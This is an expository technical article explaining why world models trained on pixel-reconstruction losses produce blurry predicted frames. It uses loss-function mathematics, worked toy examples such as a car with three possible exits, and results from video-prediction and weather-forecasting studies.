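# Blurry imagined frames in world models trained on pixel reconstruction

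## How a world model turns an imagined state into a picture

A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop, usually given the actions of an agent, such as a robot or program, in that scene. Researchers build world models so that an agent can try out actions in simulation before taking them, or learn a whole task from simulated experience. Many world models can also turn their predictions into pictures. These pictures are often blurred, with soft edges and faded small objects, and a moving object may appear as several faint copies of itself. Anyone who uses the pictures to study what a model has learned needs to know what causes the blur.

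*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) did much to shape the current idea of a world model. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a small controller to dodge fireballs inside a simulation generated by their network, then transferred it to the actual video game. Researchers now call the system by the paper's title. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) presented PlaNet, which learns a world model from camera images and uses it to plan actions. The Dreamer agents grew out of PlaNet and learn their behaviour from simulated experience.

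### From frame to latent state and back

Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, breaks such systems into four parts. The encoder takes an observed frame and produces a latent state, a compact set of numbers that stands for the frame. A recurrent network keeps a running summary of earlier latent states and actions. The dynamics model uses that summary to predict the next latent state. The decoder works in the opposite direction from the encoder and produces an image from a latent state. In Oh's notation, with x for a frame, a for an action, z for a latent state and h for the summary:

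- summary: hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- encoder: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
- dynamics: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
- decoder: x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

A hat marks a prediction, and ~ means that the value on the left is drawn at random from the distribution on the right. The encoder in World Models is simpler than this template because it uses only the current frame, without the summary.

The 2018 system compresses each frame of 64 by 64 pixels into 32 numbers, according to *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey that shares its title with the 2018 paper. With three colour values per pixel, the original frame holds 12,288 numbers.

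In the car-racing game that Ha and Schmidhuber used, the encoder turns a frame showing the track from above into a latent state. The agent chooses an action, such as turning left, and the recurrent network updates its summary with the latent state and the action. The dynamics model then computes a probability distribution over the next latent state, and the program draws one sample from it. The decoder converts the sample into a picture of the track a moment later. To look further ahead, the program feeds the sample back in place of an encoded frame and repeats the cycle. The resulting sequence of predicted states is called a rollout, and researchers call the process imagination because it uses no new observations.

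The picture never re-enters this loop, so an agent can act well on a latent state that decodes into a poor picture. PlaNet's planner compares thousands of action sequences at every time step without producing an image for any of them; Hafner and colleagues use the decoder only to provide a training signal. Some designs drop the decoder, including MuZero, a DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess. Zidan and colleagues list avoiding blurry pixel reconstructions as one advantage of models that predict abstract features instead.

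### Three pictures that look alike

A posterior latent is a latent state that the encoder infers using the current frame, and a prior latent is one that the dynamics model predicts without it. The terms come from Bayesian statistics, where a prior describes what to expect before the evidence arrives. The same decoder accepts both, so a printed frame from a world model can be any of three things.

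A decoded picture can be a reconstruction, which the decoder makes from a posterior latent. The encoder receives the frame as input, and the decoder is trained to restore it. This involves no prediction, so uncertainty about the future cannot explain a blurred reconstruction. Reconstructions still lose detail, as Ha and Schmidhuber show by printing race-track frames beside their reconstructions, and they describe the compression as lossy.

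The picture can also be a one-step prediction, decoded from the prior latent for the frame right after a real one. Or it can come from deep inside a rollout, many steps after the last real frame, where the model predicts each latent state from an earlier predicted state. Small errors may build up over these steps. Zidan and colleagues warn that an error of only 1% per step can take a model far from reality within tens of steps.

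A single strip of images can contain both reconstructions and frames from a rollout, so the caption matters. In the strips that Hafner and colleagues print for PlaNet, the first five columns are reconstructions and the rest come from a rollout. The encoder therefore received the real frame for column five but not for column six. The same strips show that a long rollout need not blur. The researchers report that predictions for the cheetah, a simulated running robot, stayed accurate to the pixel for 50 steps. This is probably a favourable case, because the model received the robot's actions and a simulated body is more predictable than a street scene.

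### One future or several

A deterministic predictor gives one output for each input, so it cannot represent several futures separately. A stochastic predictor draws random latent variables, so repeated runs from the same starting point give different futures. Oprea, Martinez-Gonzalez and colleagues reported in *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Prediction* (2020) that most deep-learning video predictors at the time were deterministic. They considered this adequate for easy cases, such as most of a car's movement, but inadequate where several outcomes are equally likely.

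*Vid2World* (2025), which describes a world model built from a video generator, clearly demonstrates the stochastic kind. The researchers ran the model several times with the same four frames from the shooting game Counter-Strike: Global Offensive and the same sequence of actions, which included switching weapons. The new weapon's shape and colour varied between runs because none of the four frames had shown it.

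World Models, PlaNet and Dreamer are all stochastic in this sense. PlaNet combines a deterministic summary, which keeps information over many steps, with a random latent variable, which allows for multiple futures. When Hafner and colleagues removed the random part, the agent failed to learn. They suggest that the tasks look random to the agent, even in a simulator, because the first images do not show the full state.

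Uncertainty about a prediction has two sources. Outcome uncertainty, called aleatoric in the technical literature, remains even for a perfect model with the same information. Model ignorance, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from too little data or experience, and it is the only one of the two that more training can reduce. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) describes the first as noise inherent in the observations and the second as uncertainty that enough data would explain away. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster, who may be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may offer 20% as a shaky best guess because of a lack of data.

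The phrase "with the same information" matters in that definition. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty, notes that measuring additional features can reduce outcome uncertainty, although collecting more examples with the same features cannot. For instance, no amount of extra training would reveal which hidden weapon the player carries, but one more frame might. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark for environments with randomness, notes that when a partial view makes distinct situations look the same to the model, the environment appears more random than it is.

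Sampling does not distinguish between the two sources of variation. *How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) describes a video model trained only on cats and dogs. Asked for a roaring lion, it might generate a large meowing cat in one run and a barking cat in the next. The outputs vary, as the weapons did, but here they vary because the training data contained no lions, and adding footage of lions would fix this. The two sources are even harder to separate over long rollouts, and Zidan and colleagues write that current estimators struggle to do so.

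### The variational autoencoder

World Models, PlaNet and Dreamer share a training method that goes back to Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce their input through a narrow code. In the variational version, the encoder outputs a distribution over codes, typically a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the latent state, and the decoder receives a random draw from it. The loss has two parts:

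loss = −E[log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first part measures reconstruction. It is small when the decoder, working from codes drawn for frame x, assigns high probability to x. The second part is the KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior distribution q departs from the prior p. In the original design the prior is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each number in the latent state costs

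½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1).

If the encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every frame, the penalty is zero and the latent number carries no information about the frame. If it outputs μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 for some frame, it specifies the number precisely, and the penalty is about 3.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Storing a detail in the latent state therefore lowers the total loss only if it improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty it adds.

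PlaNet replaces the fixed prior with the output of the dynamics model. The KL term then penalizes only the information in the posterior latent that the prior latent did not predict. The same term also trains the dynamics model, because it pulls the prior towards the posterior. The reconstruction term uses posterior latents, which are computed after the encoder has received the frame.

### Why the decoder outputs only a mean

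The formula above needs a probability for a whole image. PlaNet uses a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, for each pixel value. The decoder supplies the mean μᵢ for pixel value i, and the variance σ² is a constant. For an image with D pixel values, the negative log-likelihood is

−log p(x | z) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ)² / (2σ²) + (D/2) log σ² + (D/2) log 2π.

When σ² is 1, the middle term vanishes, leaving half the sum of squared differences between the true and decoded pixel values, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the network. Maximising the likelihood therefore minimises the squared error. Hafner and colleagues write that with unit variance, the log-likelihood equals the mean squared error up to a constant. Strictly, the two also differ in sign and by a scale factor.

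The scale factor determines how much pixel error counts relative to the KL term. With a variance of 0.01, each squared pixel error would count a hundred times as much against the KL term as it does with a variance of 1. *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) interprets the weight that designers use to balance the two parts of the loss as a choice of variance.

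A decoder of this type outputs one value per pixel and colour. The network does not estimate the variance, which is set to 1 by convention. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 1 is as wide as the range from black to white, and a sample from the distribution would hide the image in noise. Researchers display the mean instead.

If the decoder outputs 0.5, a middle grey, for some pixel, the pixel may belong to a grey wall, and the value is correct. But the decoder would output the same value if the pixel were equally likely to be black or white, because 0.5 then has the lowest expected squared error, as the next section proves.

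Other decoders do output a variance alongside the mean, including one that Kingma and Welling describe. Kendall and Gal train networks to predict a separate variance for every pixel with the loss ½e⁻ˢ(x − μ)² + ½s, where s is the logarithm of the predicted variance. A large s reduces the penalty for an error but adds a penalty of its own, which discourages the network from predicting a high variance everywhere. In their related maps for labelling street scenes, predicted outcome uncertainty is higher along object boundaries and on things far from the camera. This variance does not identify inputs unlike the training data, so Kendall and Gal also needed an estimate of model ignorance.

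### Blur and how researchers measure it

Blur here means the loss of fine spatial detail in an image. It includes soft edges, washed-out texture, and ghosts, which are faint copies of an object in places where it might be. A sharp image of the wrong weapon is an error, but it doesn't count as blur.

Researchers usually judge predicted frames by a handful of standard measures:

- MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between predicted and true pixel values.
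- PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, puts the MSE on a logarithmic scale in decibels, where higher is better.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches of the two images.
- LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, passes both images through a trained vision network and measures the distance between the features it computes, so that lower is better.
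- FVD, the Fréchet video distance, compares the feature statistics of a set of generated videos with those of a set of real ones.

Older pixel measures remain in use. *UniWorld* (2026), a paper on real-time visual simulation, reports a PSNR of about 13.4 decibels, excluding the first frame. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is an MSE of roughly 0.046, or a typical error of a fifth of the full range. The score cannot distinguish soft frames from frames with sharp objects in the wrong places. *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (2026) rates PSNR as a poorer match for human perception than SSIM or measures that use learned features. As *WorldPack* (2025) explains, FVD measures the distance between whole sets of videos, so it cannot diagnose a particular frame.

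One decoded frame thus gives little evidence of why it is blurry. A grey smear where a ball should be could come from uncertainty about where the ball will go, from a squared-error loss that rewards averages, or from a latent state that never held the ball's details.

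## Blur as a product of the loss function

One explanation for blurred frames is the training loss. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by outputting the average of the possible frames, which is usually blurry even when each possible frame is sharp. This explanation applies most directly to deterministic predictors, which must output a single next frame from past frames. World Models and Dreamer compute their pixel loss on reconstructions from latent states, which the encoder infers from input that includes the frame being reconstructed, so the explanation does not apply to them unchanged.

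### Why the average has the lowest squared error

Let X be the true next frame, written as a list of pixel values. The past frames do not settle X, but they make some versions of it more probable than others. Let m be the conditional mean, the average of all possible frames weighted by their probability, and let a be the frame that the network outputs. The error splits into two parts:

X − a = (X − m) + (m − a)

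Squaring both sides and averaging over the outcomes (written E) gives

E‖X − a‖² = E‖X − m‖² + 2(m − a)·E[X − m] + ‖m − a‖².

The middle term is zero, because the deviations of X from its own mean cancel out. That leaves

E‖X − a‖² = E‖X − m‖² + ‖m − a‖².

The first term on the right is the total variance of the outcomes, which the network's output does not affect. The second is the squared distance between the output and the conditional mean. It is zero only when the network outputs the mean, so the mean is the best single answer. For a pixel that is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), predicting middle grey gives an average squared error of 0.25, while predicting either black or white gives 0.5.

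The proof makes no assumptions about the network and does not require outcomes to be normally distributed. If only one outcome is possible, the variance is zero and the mean is that outcome, as sharp as the real frame. Squared error therefore does not blur a fully predictable scene if the network has learned to predict it.

The appearance of the mean depends on how far apart the possible outcomes are. If a white bar four pixels wide on a black background is equally likely to be in any of three positions, each one pixel apart, the mean has brightness 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1, 2/3, 1/3 across six pixels, which looks like a bar with soft edges. If the three positions are too far apart to overlap, the mean contains three faint copies of the bar, each with brightness 1/3.

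Predicting something other than pixels does not by itself prevent averaging, because the mean minimizes expected squared error for any list of numbers. *VFMF* (2025) describes world models that predict the features of a pretrained vision network. If trained with squared error, these models approximate the conditional mean of the features, and their forecasts blur when a short context leaves many futures possible.

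### A car with three exits

For example, suppose a white car covers 16 pixels of an otherwise black frame. The car is about to leave a car park by one of three equally likely exits, and the three places where it may appear do not overlap. White pixels have a value of 1 and black pixels a value of 0, and the loss sums the errors over all pixels.

The averaged frame shows a car at every exit with a brightness of 1/3. Whichever exit the real car takes, 16 pixels are too dark by 2/3 and 32 pixels are too bright by 1/3, so the squared error is 16 × 4/9 + 32 × 1/9, or 10.67. A blank frame has an error of 16. A frame with one solid car has no error if the exit is right and an error of 32 if it is wrong, because 16 pixels lack the real car and another 16 show a false one. The guess is wrong two times in three, so the expected error is 21.33, twice that of the averaged frame.

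These figures agree with the formula. Each of the 48 exit pixels has a variance of 1/3 × 2/3, for a total of 10.67. The squared distance from the mean is 5.33 for the blank frame and 10.67 for the committed frame, and adding this total variance gives 16 and 21.33.

Meteorologists have long called the extra error from a misplaced feature the "double penalty". *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that puts a real storm in the wrong place. The forecast is penalized once where the storm is missing and again where it is wrongly predicted. A forecast with no storm is penalized only once, so a network trained on squared error learns to weaken any storm it cannot place.

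### The median and the vanishing car

Absolute error, or L1, charges for the size of each pixel difference without squaring it. Suppose that a pixel will be white with probability p and the network outputs a shade a between 0 and 1. The expected cost is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a = p + (1 − 2p)a.

When p is below one half, the cost rises with a, so the best output is pure black. When p is above one half, the best output is pure white. In the car park every exit pixel has p = 1/3, and the best frame is blank:

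| Output frame | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Three faint cars (the mean) | 10.67 | 21.33 |
| No car (the median) | 16 | 16 |
| One solid car | 21.33 | 21.33 |

The car disappears under absolute error, even though every possible future contains one, because absolute error selects the median, the value with equal probability on either side. Raising the output slightly adds a fixed amount of error for every outcome below it and removes the same amount for every outcome above it, however far away those outcomes are. Under squared error, the same adjustment changes the error more for distant outcomes, so the output that minimizes the expected error is the mean.

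The choice of loss function can reverse a ranking of forecasters. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives an example with a simulated asset price. One forecaster knew how volatile the price was each day and always gave the true conditional mean, while another had no information and always answered 0.05. The informed forecaster had a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the constant answer had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). This happened because the price was usually low with occasional large jumps, so its median was less than half its mean. The near-zero answer corresponds to the blank frame in the car park.

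Absolute error can also sharpen a picture. For the four-pixel bar, the median is white at every pixel the bar covers in at least two of its three positions, which gives a crisp bar in the middle position. If the car takes one exit with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2, minimising absolute error gives a solid car at the likely exit, while minimising squared error gives a car at 60% brightness there and a fainter one at 20% at each of the others. With only two equally likely exits, the mean, the blank frame and the solid car all have the same absolute error of 16.

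Some changes to the loss do not change the optimal output. Gneiting reports that, under mild conditions, the mean minimizes the expected loss if and only if the loss is a Bregman function. Squared error and binary cross-entropy, a common reconstruction loss for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, are both Bregman functions, so replacing squared error with cross-entropy still trains the network towards the conditional mean.

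### Why PSNR favours blur

The loss for the solid car was exactly twice the loss for the averaged frame, which follows from a more general result. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) studied the restoration of damaged images, where several originals could explain the same damaged picture. They proved that a random draw from the true distribution of possible originals has, on average, exactly twice the lowest attainable squared error. The same mathematics applies when several futures could follow the same past.

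The proof takes one step from the formula above. Let the output be a frame S, drawn independently of the real frame X but from the same distribution. Then

E‖X − S‖² = E‖X − m‖² + E‖S − m‖² = 2 E‖X − m‖².

S varies around the mean as much as X does, so the expected squared error of a random draw is twice the variance. In the version of the car park with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the loss is 8.96 for the averaged frame and 17.92 for a random draw. Always choosing the most likely exit gives a loss of 12.8, so not every sharp guess doubles the loss.

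Doubling the MSE lowers the PSNR by about 3 decibels. A perfect model of the car park that outputs one of the three possible futures at random therefore has a PSNR 3 decibels below that of the frame with three ghosts, and 1.2 decibels below that of the blank frame.

Blau and Michaeli compared 16 methods for enlarging images and found that those with the most natural-looking output had a root-mean-square error nearly √2 times that of the most accurate ones, or nearly twice the MSE. They also proved that accuracy trades off against realism under any measure that compares an output with the original, including SSIM and distances between learned features. In their tests, the trade-off was milder for measures that better capture similarity in meaning.

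Making outputs realistic need not more than double the lowest attainable MSE, D*. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) shows that outputs statistically indistinguishable from real images can have an MSE as low as D* + P*², where P* is the distance between the distribution of averaged images and that of real ones. Suppose a single value has a bell-curve distribution with variance 1 and is observed with added noise of the same variance. Predicting the mean given the observation has an MSE of 0.5, while drawing at random from the possible values given the observation has an MSE of 1. Scaling up the means until they vary as much as real values do has an MSE of about 0.59.

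Researchers often test stochastic predictors by drawing many samples and scoring only the closest one. In the car park this reverses the ranking, because at least one of 100 draws will almost certainly have the right exit and zero error. But real video has far more possible outcomes than 100 draws can cover. In *Stochastic Adversarial Video Prediction*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2018) scored the best of 100 samples on videos of a robot arm pushing objects. An earlier model still had the highest PSNR, though they describe its frames as blurry and unrealistic.

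### Changing the loss with the data held fixed

Blur depends on the loss function as well as on the uncertainty of the future. Since 2015 researchers have tried many replacements for squared error, and the predicted frames have changed with the loss.

Goroshin, Mathieu and LeCun (2015) gave an early account of the problem in *Learning to Linearize Under Uncertainty*. To learn features that change steadily as a video plays, they trained a network to predict the third frame of a rotating object from the first two. They added uncertainty by skipping a frame at random, so that after views at 0° and 20° the object might appear at either 40° or 60°. With a squared-error loss, the generated images were blurry, although the same architecture and loss had produced sharper images when the rotation was regular.

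They then added a latent variable of three numbers and, during training, adjusted it for each example using the true third frame. This restored part of the sharpness, even though the loss on the pixels was still squared error. They also trained a linear predictor to tell from those numbers whether a frame had been skipped, and concluded that the variable had captured the uncertainty. The experiment therefore only partly supports blaming the loss, because squared error blurred the image only when the network lacked a piece of information about the outcome.

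Two of the same researchers tested the loss itself in *Deep Multi-Scale Video Prediction Beyond Mean Square Error* (Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun, 2015). Their network received four frames and predicted the next one, and they fed its output back in to obtain a second. They trained on sports videos and tested on 378 clips from UCF101, a collection of human actions, scoring only the moving parts of each picture. Besides squared and absolute error they tried two additions:

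- A gradient difference loss compares the brightness steps between neighbouring pixels in the predicted and true frames. A soft edge has smaller steps than a sharp one and so costs more.
- An adversarial loss comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish predicted frames from real ones. An average of two futures is easy to recognise as false, while either future on its own is not. The researchers kept a pixel loss alongside it to hold the prediction near the true frame.

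| Training loss | PSNR, first frame | PSNR, second frame | Sharpness score, first frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 27.6 | 22.5 | 24.7 |
| Absolute error | 28.7 | 23.8 | 24.8 |
| Absolute error + gradient difference | 29.4 | 24.9 | 25.0 |
| Absolute error + gradient difference* | 29.9 | 26.4 | 25.0 |
| Adversarial* | 30.6 | 26.1 | 25.2 |
| Adversarial + gradient difference* | 31.5 | 28.0 | 25.4 |
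| None: copy the last frame | 28.6 | 26.3 | 24.6 |
| None: extend the visible motion | 31.6 | 28.2 | 25.3 |

Higher is better in every column. An asterisk marks models trained further on larger image patches, so the first three rows give the cleanest comparison. In those rows, each change of loss improved both accuracy and sharpness.

The table supports the theory less clearly than it seems to. A network that had reached the conditional mean would have the lowest MSE and therefore the highest PSNR. But the network trained on squared error had the lowest PSNR of any network in the table, and it did worse than copying the last frame. Mathieu and colleagues remark on this odd result. Most likely, the network was still far from the conditional mean, perhaps because of the short training patches or the move from sports clips to a different dataset. If so, some of its blur came from poor learning,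 and the better losses may have helped partly by making the network easier to train.

The sharpness score compares edges in the prediction with those at the same location in the true frame, so it penalises a crisp edge in the wrong place. This is why a copied frame has the lowest score in the column even though it is as sharp as any real frame.

Blau and Michaeli's own experiment better isolates the effect of the loss. They trained a network to remove heavy noise from images of handwritten digits, using squared error plus an adversarial loss with an adjustable weight. They kept the digits and noise the same and raised the weight from 0 to 0.3, which gradually changed the output from blurred and accurate to sharp and inaccurate.

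Lee and colleagues compared squared and absolute error in an appendix. They trained a deterministic model and a stochastic one with each loss on the robot-arm videos. Squared error tended to give blurrier frames and a higher PSNR, as the theory predicts. Absolute error gave frames that looked better and were closer to the true frames when compared using the features of a trained vision network.

In one exception, the stochastic model trained with absolute error had the highest PSNR of all when the models also received the robot's actions. Lee and colleagues suggest that absolute error helped this model keep different futures separate, while squared error still averaged some of them. In another of their tests, on videos of people waving, a stochastic model trained with absolute error lost the small limbs after a while. This resembles the vanishing car, although they did not test whether the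 median was the cause.

Another approach is to penalise small errors of position only lightly. In *Comparing Correspondences*, Geng, Hamilton and Owens (2021) use a network that estimates motion between images to match each pixel of the predicted frame to a pixel of the true frame, then compare the colours of the matched pixels. A ghost gets a high loss because it matches nothing well, while a sharp car slightly out of place gets a low loss that increases with its distance from the correct position.

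They illustrated the idea with a toy car whose position varied at random around the centre of a picture, and searched for the single image with the lowest expected loss. Under ordinary absolute error, the car in that image was blurred, and more so when its position varied more. Under the new loss, with the same possible positions, the car was crisp and centred.

Geng and colleagues trained the same network on real driving videos with and without the matching step. On KITTI, a set of street scenes filmed from a car, matching lowered the perceptual distance LPIPS from 0.499 to 0.403 for squared error and from 0.438 to 0.359 for absolute error. The effect on human judges was smaller. With squared error, the share of generated videos that people took for real rose from 13.4% to 15.2%. Combining absolute error with a loss on learned features lowered LPIPS to 0.213 without any matching. Part of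 that advantage probably comes from training on a loss close to what LPIPS measures.

Weather forecasting supplies the most striking recent case. GraphCast, a deterministic network from Google DeepMind, predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead, and its forecasts are too smooth. Subich and colleagues explain why with a simplified forecast of one quantity with variance 1. Let σ be the strength of the forecast's variations and ρ its correlation with the truth. The MSE is

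σ² + 1 − 2σρ = (σ − 1)² + 2σ(1 − ρ),

which is lowest at σ = ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, halving the strength of the forecast cuts the error from 1 to 0.75. Fine detail is the hardest part of the weather to predict, so it fades the most.

The new loss replaces σ in the last term with the larger of σ² and 1. Weakening the forecast then no longer shrinks that term, and the best strength is 1 whatever the correlation. Subich and colleagues apply this loss separately at each spatial scale. They fine-tuned GraphCast with it for about 26 GPU-days on weather data the model had already trained on. The model's effective resolution, roughly the finest scale at which a forecast keeps realistic variation, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, and it predicted the strength of tropical cyclones more accurately.

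The new model was compared with the original GraphCast, not with a copy given the same extra training under the old loss. That probably matters little, because in a separate training run with ordinary MSE, the strength of the tracked fine detail stayed close to its correlation with the truth, as the formula predicts. The case matters because the new model gives sharp forecasts even though it is still deterministic.

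Recent world models show the same separation between appearance and pixel accuracy. *Beckmann World Models* (2026) compares two versions of a model, started from the same checkpoint, on robot videos. Adding a loss on learned features improved measures of appearance, including FVD, without a corresponding gain in pixel accuracy.

### When the stillest video scores best

Averaging can remove movement as well as detail. In *Frozen Flows Forget*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a robot-arm world model that receives a starting image and a goal image and fills in the steps between. The model predicts latent states from a fixed vision network, and a decoder turns them into frames. In the original model, the object that the arm should carry never moved. Retraining with a loss on latent states made the object move, but in sudden jumps.

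Chen and colleagues then added losses on the decoded frames and their features. On 100 demonstrations, one run of the new version produced 29% of the real amount of motion, up from 11%, and spread it more evenly over time. In a second pair of runs, the new version improved the pixel error but not the motion.

Among the variants tested, the one with the lowest pixel L1 had some of the worst motion. Its best run had an error of 13.52, compared with 13.68 for the best run of the preferred version. But its total motion was between 19 and 31 on the study's scale, compared with 41 to 64 for the preferred version, and it had gone back to making most of its movement in a few jumps. A researcher choosing by pixel error alone would have selected it. The comparison covers only five difficult demonstrations and the ranges of pixel error overlap, so it is better evidence that pixel error can be misleading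 than that one model is better than another.

They attribute the result to uncertainty about the future, because the average of many plausible frames is blurred and nearly static, and L1 is lowest near that average. Strictly, the median frame has the lowest expected L1, and for a small moving object it can be even more misleading than the average. Suppose a cup will move from a table to a basket, but it is uncertain when it will leave. The median frame shows the cup on the table until it has probably left, and in the basket once it has probably arrived. In between, the cup may disappear from the frame because it isn't likely enough to be in any one place. Chen and colleagues saw similar jumps, though they attribute them to sparse training signals confined to latent states.

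Another of their results suggests that the future was not very uncertain in this task. They trained SimVP, a standard video predictor, on a larger set of the same kind of demonstrations. Given only the first and last frames, it reproduced the timing of the real motion. The information needed to predict the movement was therefore available, but the latent model had not learned to use it. Even when the future is predictable, a model that has not learned when an object moves can lower its pixel error by predicting little movement.

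### What a new loss leaves unchanged

Blur is partly an artefact of training, but it also reflects uncertainty about the future, which none of these changes of loss reduced. In Gneiting's analysis, a forecaster who knows the probabilities of all outcomes but may give only one answer must reduce them to a summary, and the loss determines which summary is best. In the car park, the car has a 1/3 chance of taking each exit, whatever the loss. The best prediction under squared error is a frame with three faint cars, and under absolute error it is an empty frame. An ideal adversarial loss produces one solid car, which is in the wrong place two times out of three.

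Experiments show that the sharpness of a predicted frame is not a sign of confidence. When Mathieu and colleagues used their adversarial model to predict further ahead, the frames stayed realistic but no longer resembled the true ones. Geng and colleagues' predicted toy car is crisp and sits in the centre of its range of possible positions, although it could be anywhere in that range. Subich and colleagues' forecasts have storms of realistic strength, but they note that physical limits to predictability still restrict how well the fine detail can match the truth.

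The reply holds exactly only if the network has already learned the right probabilities. Until then, the loss also affects what the network learns. Goroshin and colleagues warn that training towards an average may leave the encoder with features that distinguish poorly between situations. Subich and colleagues observe that weather networks learn to smooth fine detail faster than they learn to predict it. A blurry frame can therefore lack detail that the network would learn to predict with more training, and a better loss may improve the predictions as well as the picture.

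A network can also output more than one summary. The model in *Decoupled Drift-Diffusion World Models for Consistent Future Frame Prediction* (2026) predicts both a conditional mean for the next latent state and a map of the variance at each location. For the car park, a pixel version of the variance map would mark all three exits as uncertain and the rest of the frame as certain. The mean alone does not show this to a viewer who cannot tell a ghost from a grey object. The two maps together still do not show that there is only one car, because they would be the same if a separate car could appear at each exit, independently, with probability 1/3.

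## Blur as a sign of an uncertain future

A network trained with squared error to predict a frame directly from earlier ones minimises its expected error by outputting the average of the possible frames, weighted by their probabilities. If it has learned the right probabilities, its output is sharp where all the possible futures agree and soft or ghostly where they differ. A viewer could then use the blur to see which parts of the prediction are uncertain. This reading is exact in some simple scenes, and experiments with real predictors partly support it. It fails for ordinary images because many different sets of possible futures have the same average.

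### Scenes where blur measures uncertainty exactly

Suppose that a pixel can only be black (0) or white (1), and that it will be white with probability p. Its average value is p, so its brightness in an ideal prediction equals the probability. Its variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The brightness therefore determines the uncertainty, which is zero for pure black and pure white and highest, at 0.25, for middle grey. In the car park example, a viewer who knows that the car is white and the ground is black can read a ghost with brightness 1/3 as a 1/3 chance that the car will be there.

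This works for any two known colours. If the background has value b and the object has value c, the average is m = b + (c − b)p, and the viewer can calculate p = (m − b)/(c − b).

Blur can also measure uncertainty about position. Let o(u) be the brightness of an object at pixel u on a black background, and suppose that the object shifts by s pixels with probability P(s). The average frame is

m(u) = Σₛ P(s) o(u − s).

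This operation is a convolution, which smears the object according to the distribution of its shifts. If the object is a single bright dot, the average frame is a picture of the distribution.

For a larger object, the variance of the blurred shape equals the variance of the sharp shape plus the variance of the shift, if brightness is treated as a distribution across pixels. The four-pixel bar in the previous section, averaged over equally likely shifts of −1, 0 and +1 pixels, has a variance of 1.92 square pixels, which is the sum of 1.25 for the sharp bar and 0.67 for the shift. A viewer who knows the object's sharp shape can therefore measure how uncertain its position is.

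Fine detail fades first for the same mathematical reason. If the shift follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one pixel, smooth stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep 95% of their contrast in the average, while stripes that repeat every 4 pixels keep 29%.

A predictor can also represent the possible shifts explicitly. *Unsupervised Learning for Physical Interaction through Video Prediction* (Finn, Goodfellow and Levine, 2016) describes a network that predicts a distribution over the motion of pixels, based on previous frames and a robot's actions. This distribution gives the spread of possible motions directly, so it doesn't have to be inferred from the blur.

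In images with many shades, missing detail can still measure uncertainty when averaged over many predictions. Subich and colleagues analyse a simplified forecast of a quantity with variance 1. Squared error is lowest when the forecast's amplitude equals its correlation ρ with the truth. The forecast then has a variance of ρ² and an error of 1 − ρ², so the missing variance equals the remaining error. If fine detail in a set of predictions has half the amplitude it has in the real frames, the model could not predict about 75% of that detail's variance. This calculation assumes that training has reached the optimum, requires the real frames for comparison, and gives a single figure for the whole set.

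### Ghost cars at a simulated junction

In *Learning in an Uncertain World*, Rupprecht, Laina and colleagues (2017) tested a network on a simulated scene whose uncertainty they controlled. A car approaches a junction from a random direction, slows down and leaves by one of three equally likely routes. The network received one frame and had to predict the last frame of the sequence, in which the car is about to leave the picture.

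While the car was still approaching, the network drew three ghost cars, one at each exit. Once the car had begun to turn right, it drew one clear car at the correct exit. The network and its loss function were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference. The input frame revealed more about the car's route in the second case. This is good evidence that blur can vary with uncertainty about the outcome, although the researchers show only one sequence and do not measure whether the ghosts had the expected brightness of 1/3.

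Another version of the model has three outputs, called hypotheses. For each training example, almost all of the correction goes to the hypothesis closest to the true frame, so the hypotheses can specialise in different outcomes. Before the turn, each hypothesis showed the car at a different exit. After the turn began, all three showed it at the same exit, with small differences in position and angle.

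Faint ghosts remained in the separate hypotheses. To keep every output in use, the training method gives 5% of the weight to the hypotheses that are not closest, which pulls each of them slightly towards the overall average. With three equally likely exits, this should leave ghosts with a brightness of about 2.5%. That brightness comes from a training setting and does not show the probability of each exit, which is one in three.

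Rupprecht and colleagues then turned to real videos from NTU RGB-D, a collection of filmed human actions. The network had to predict how the picture would look at the end of an action. For people putting on a hat or cap, they report these results:

| Number of hypotheses | Sharpness | Squared error of the best hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 319.5 | 960.6 |
| 5 | 359.2 | 808.2 |
| 10 | 419.7 | 728.5 |

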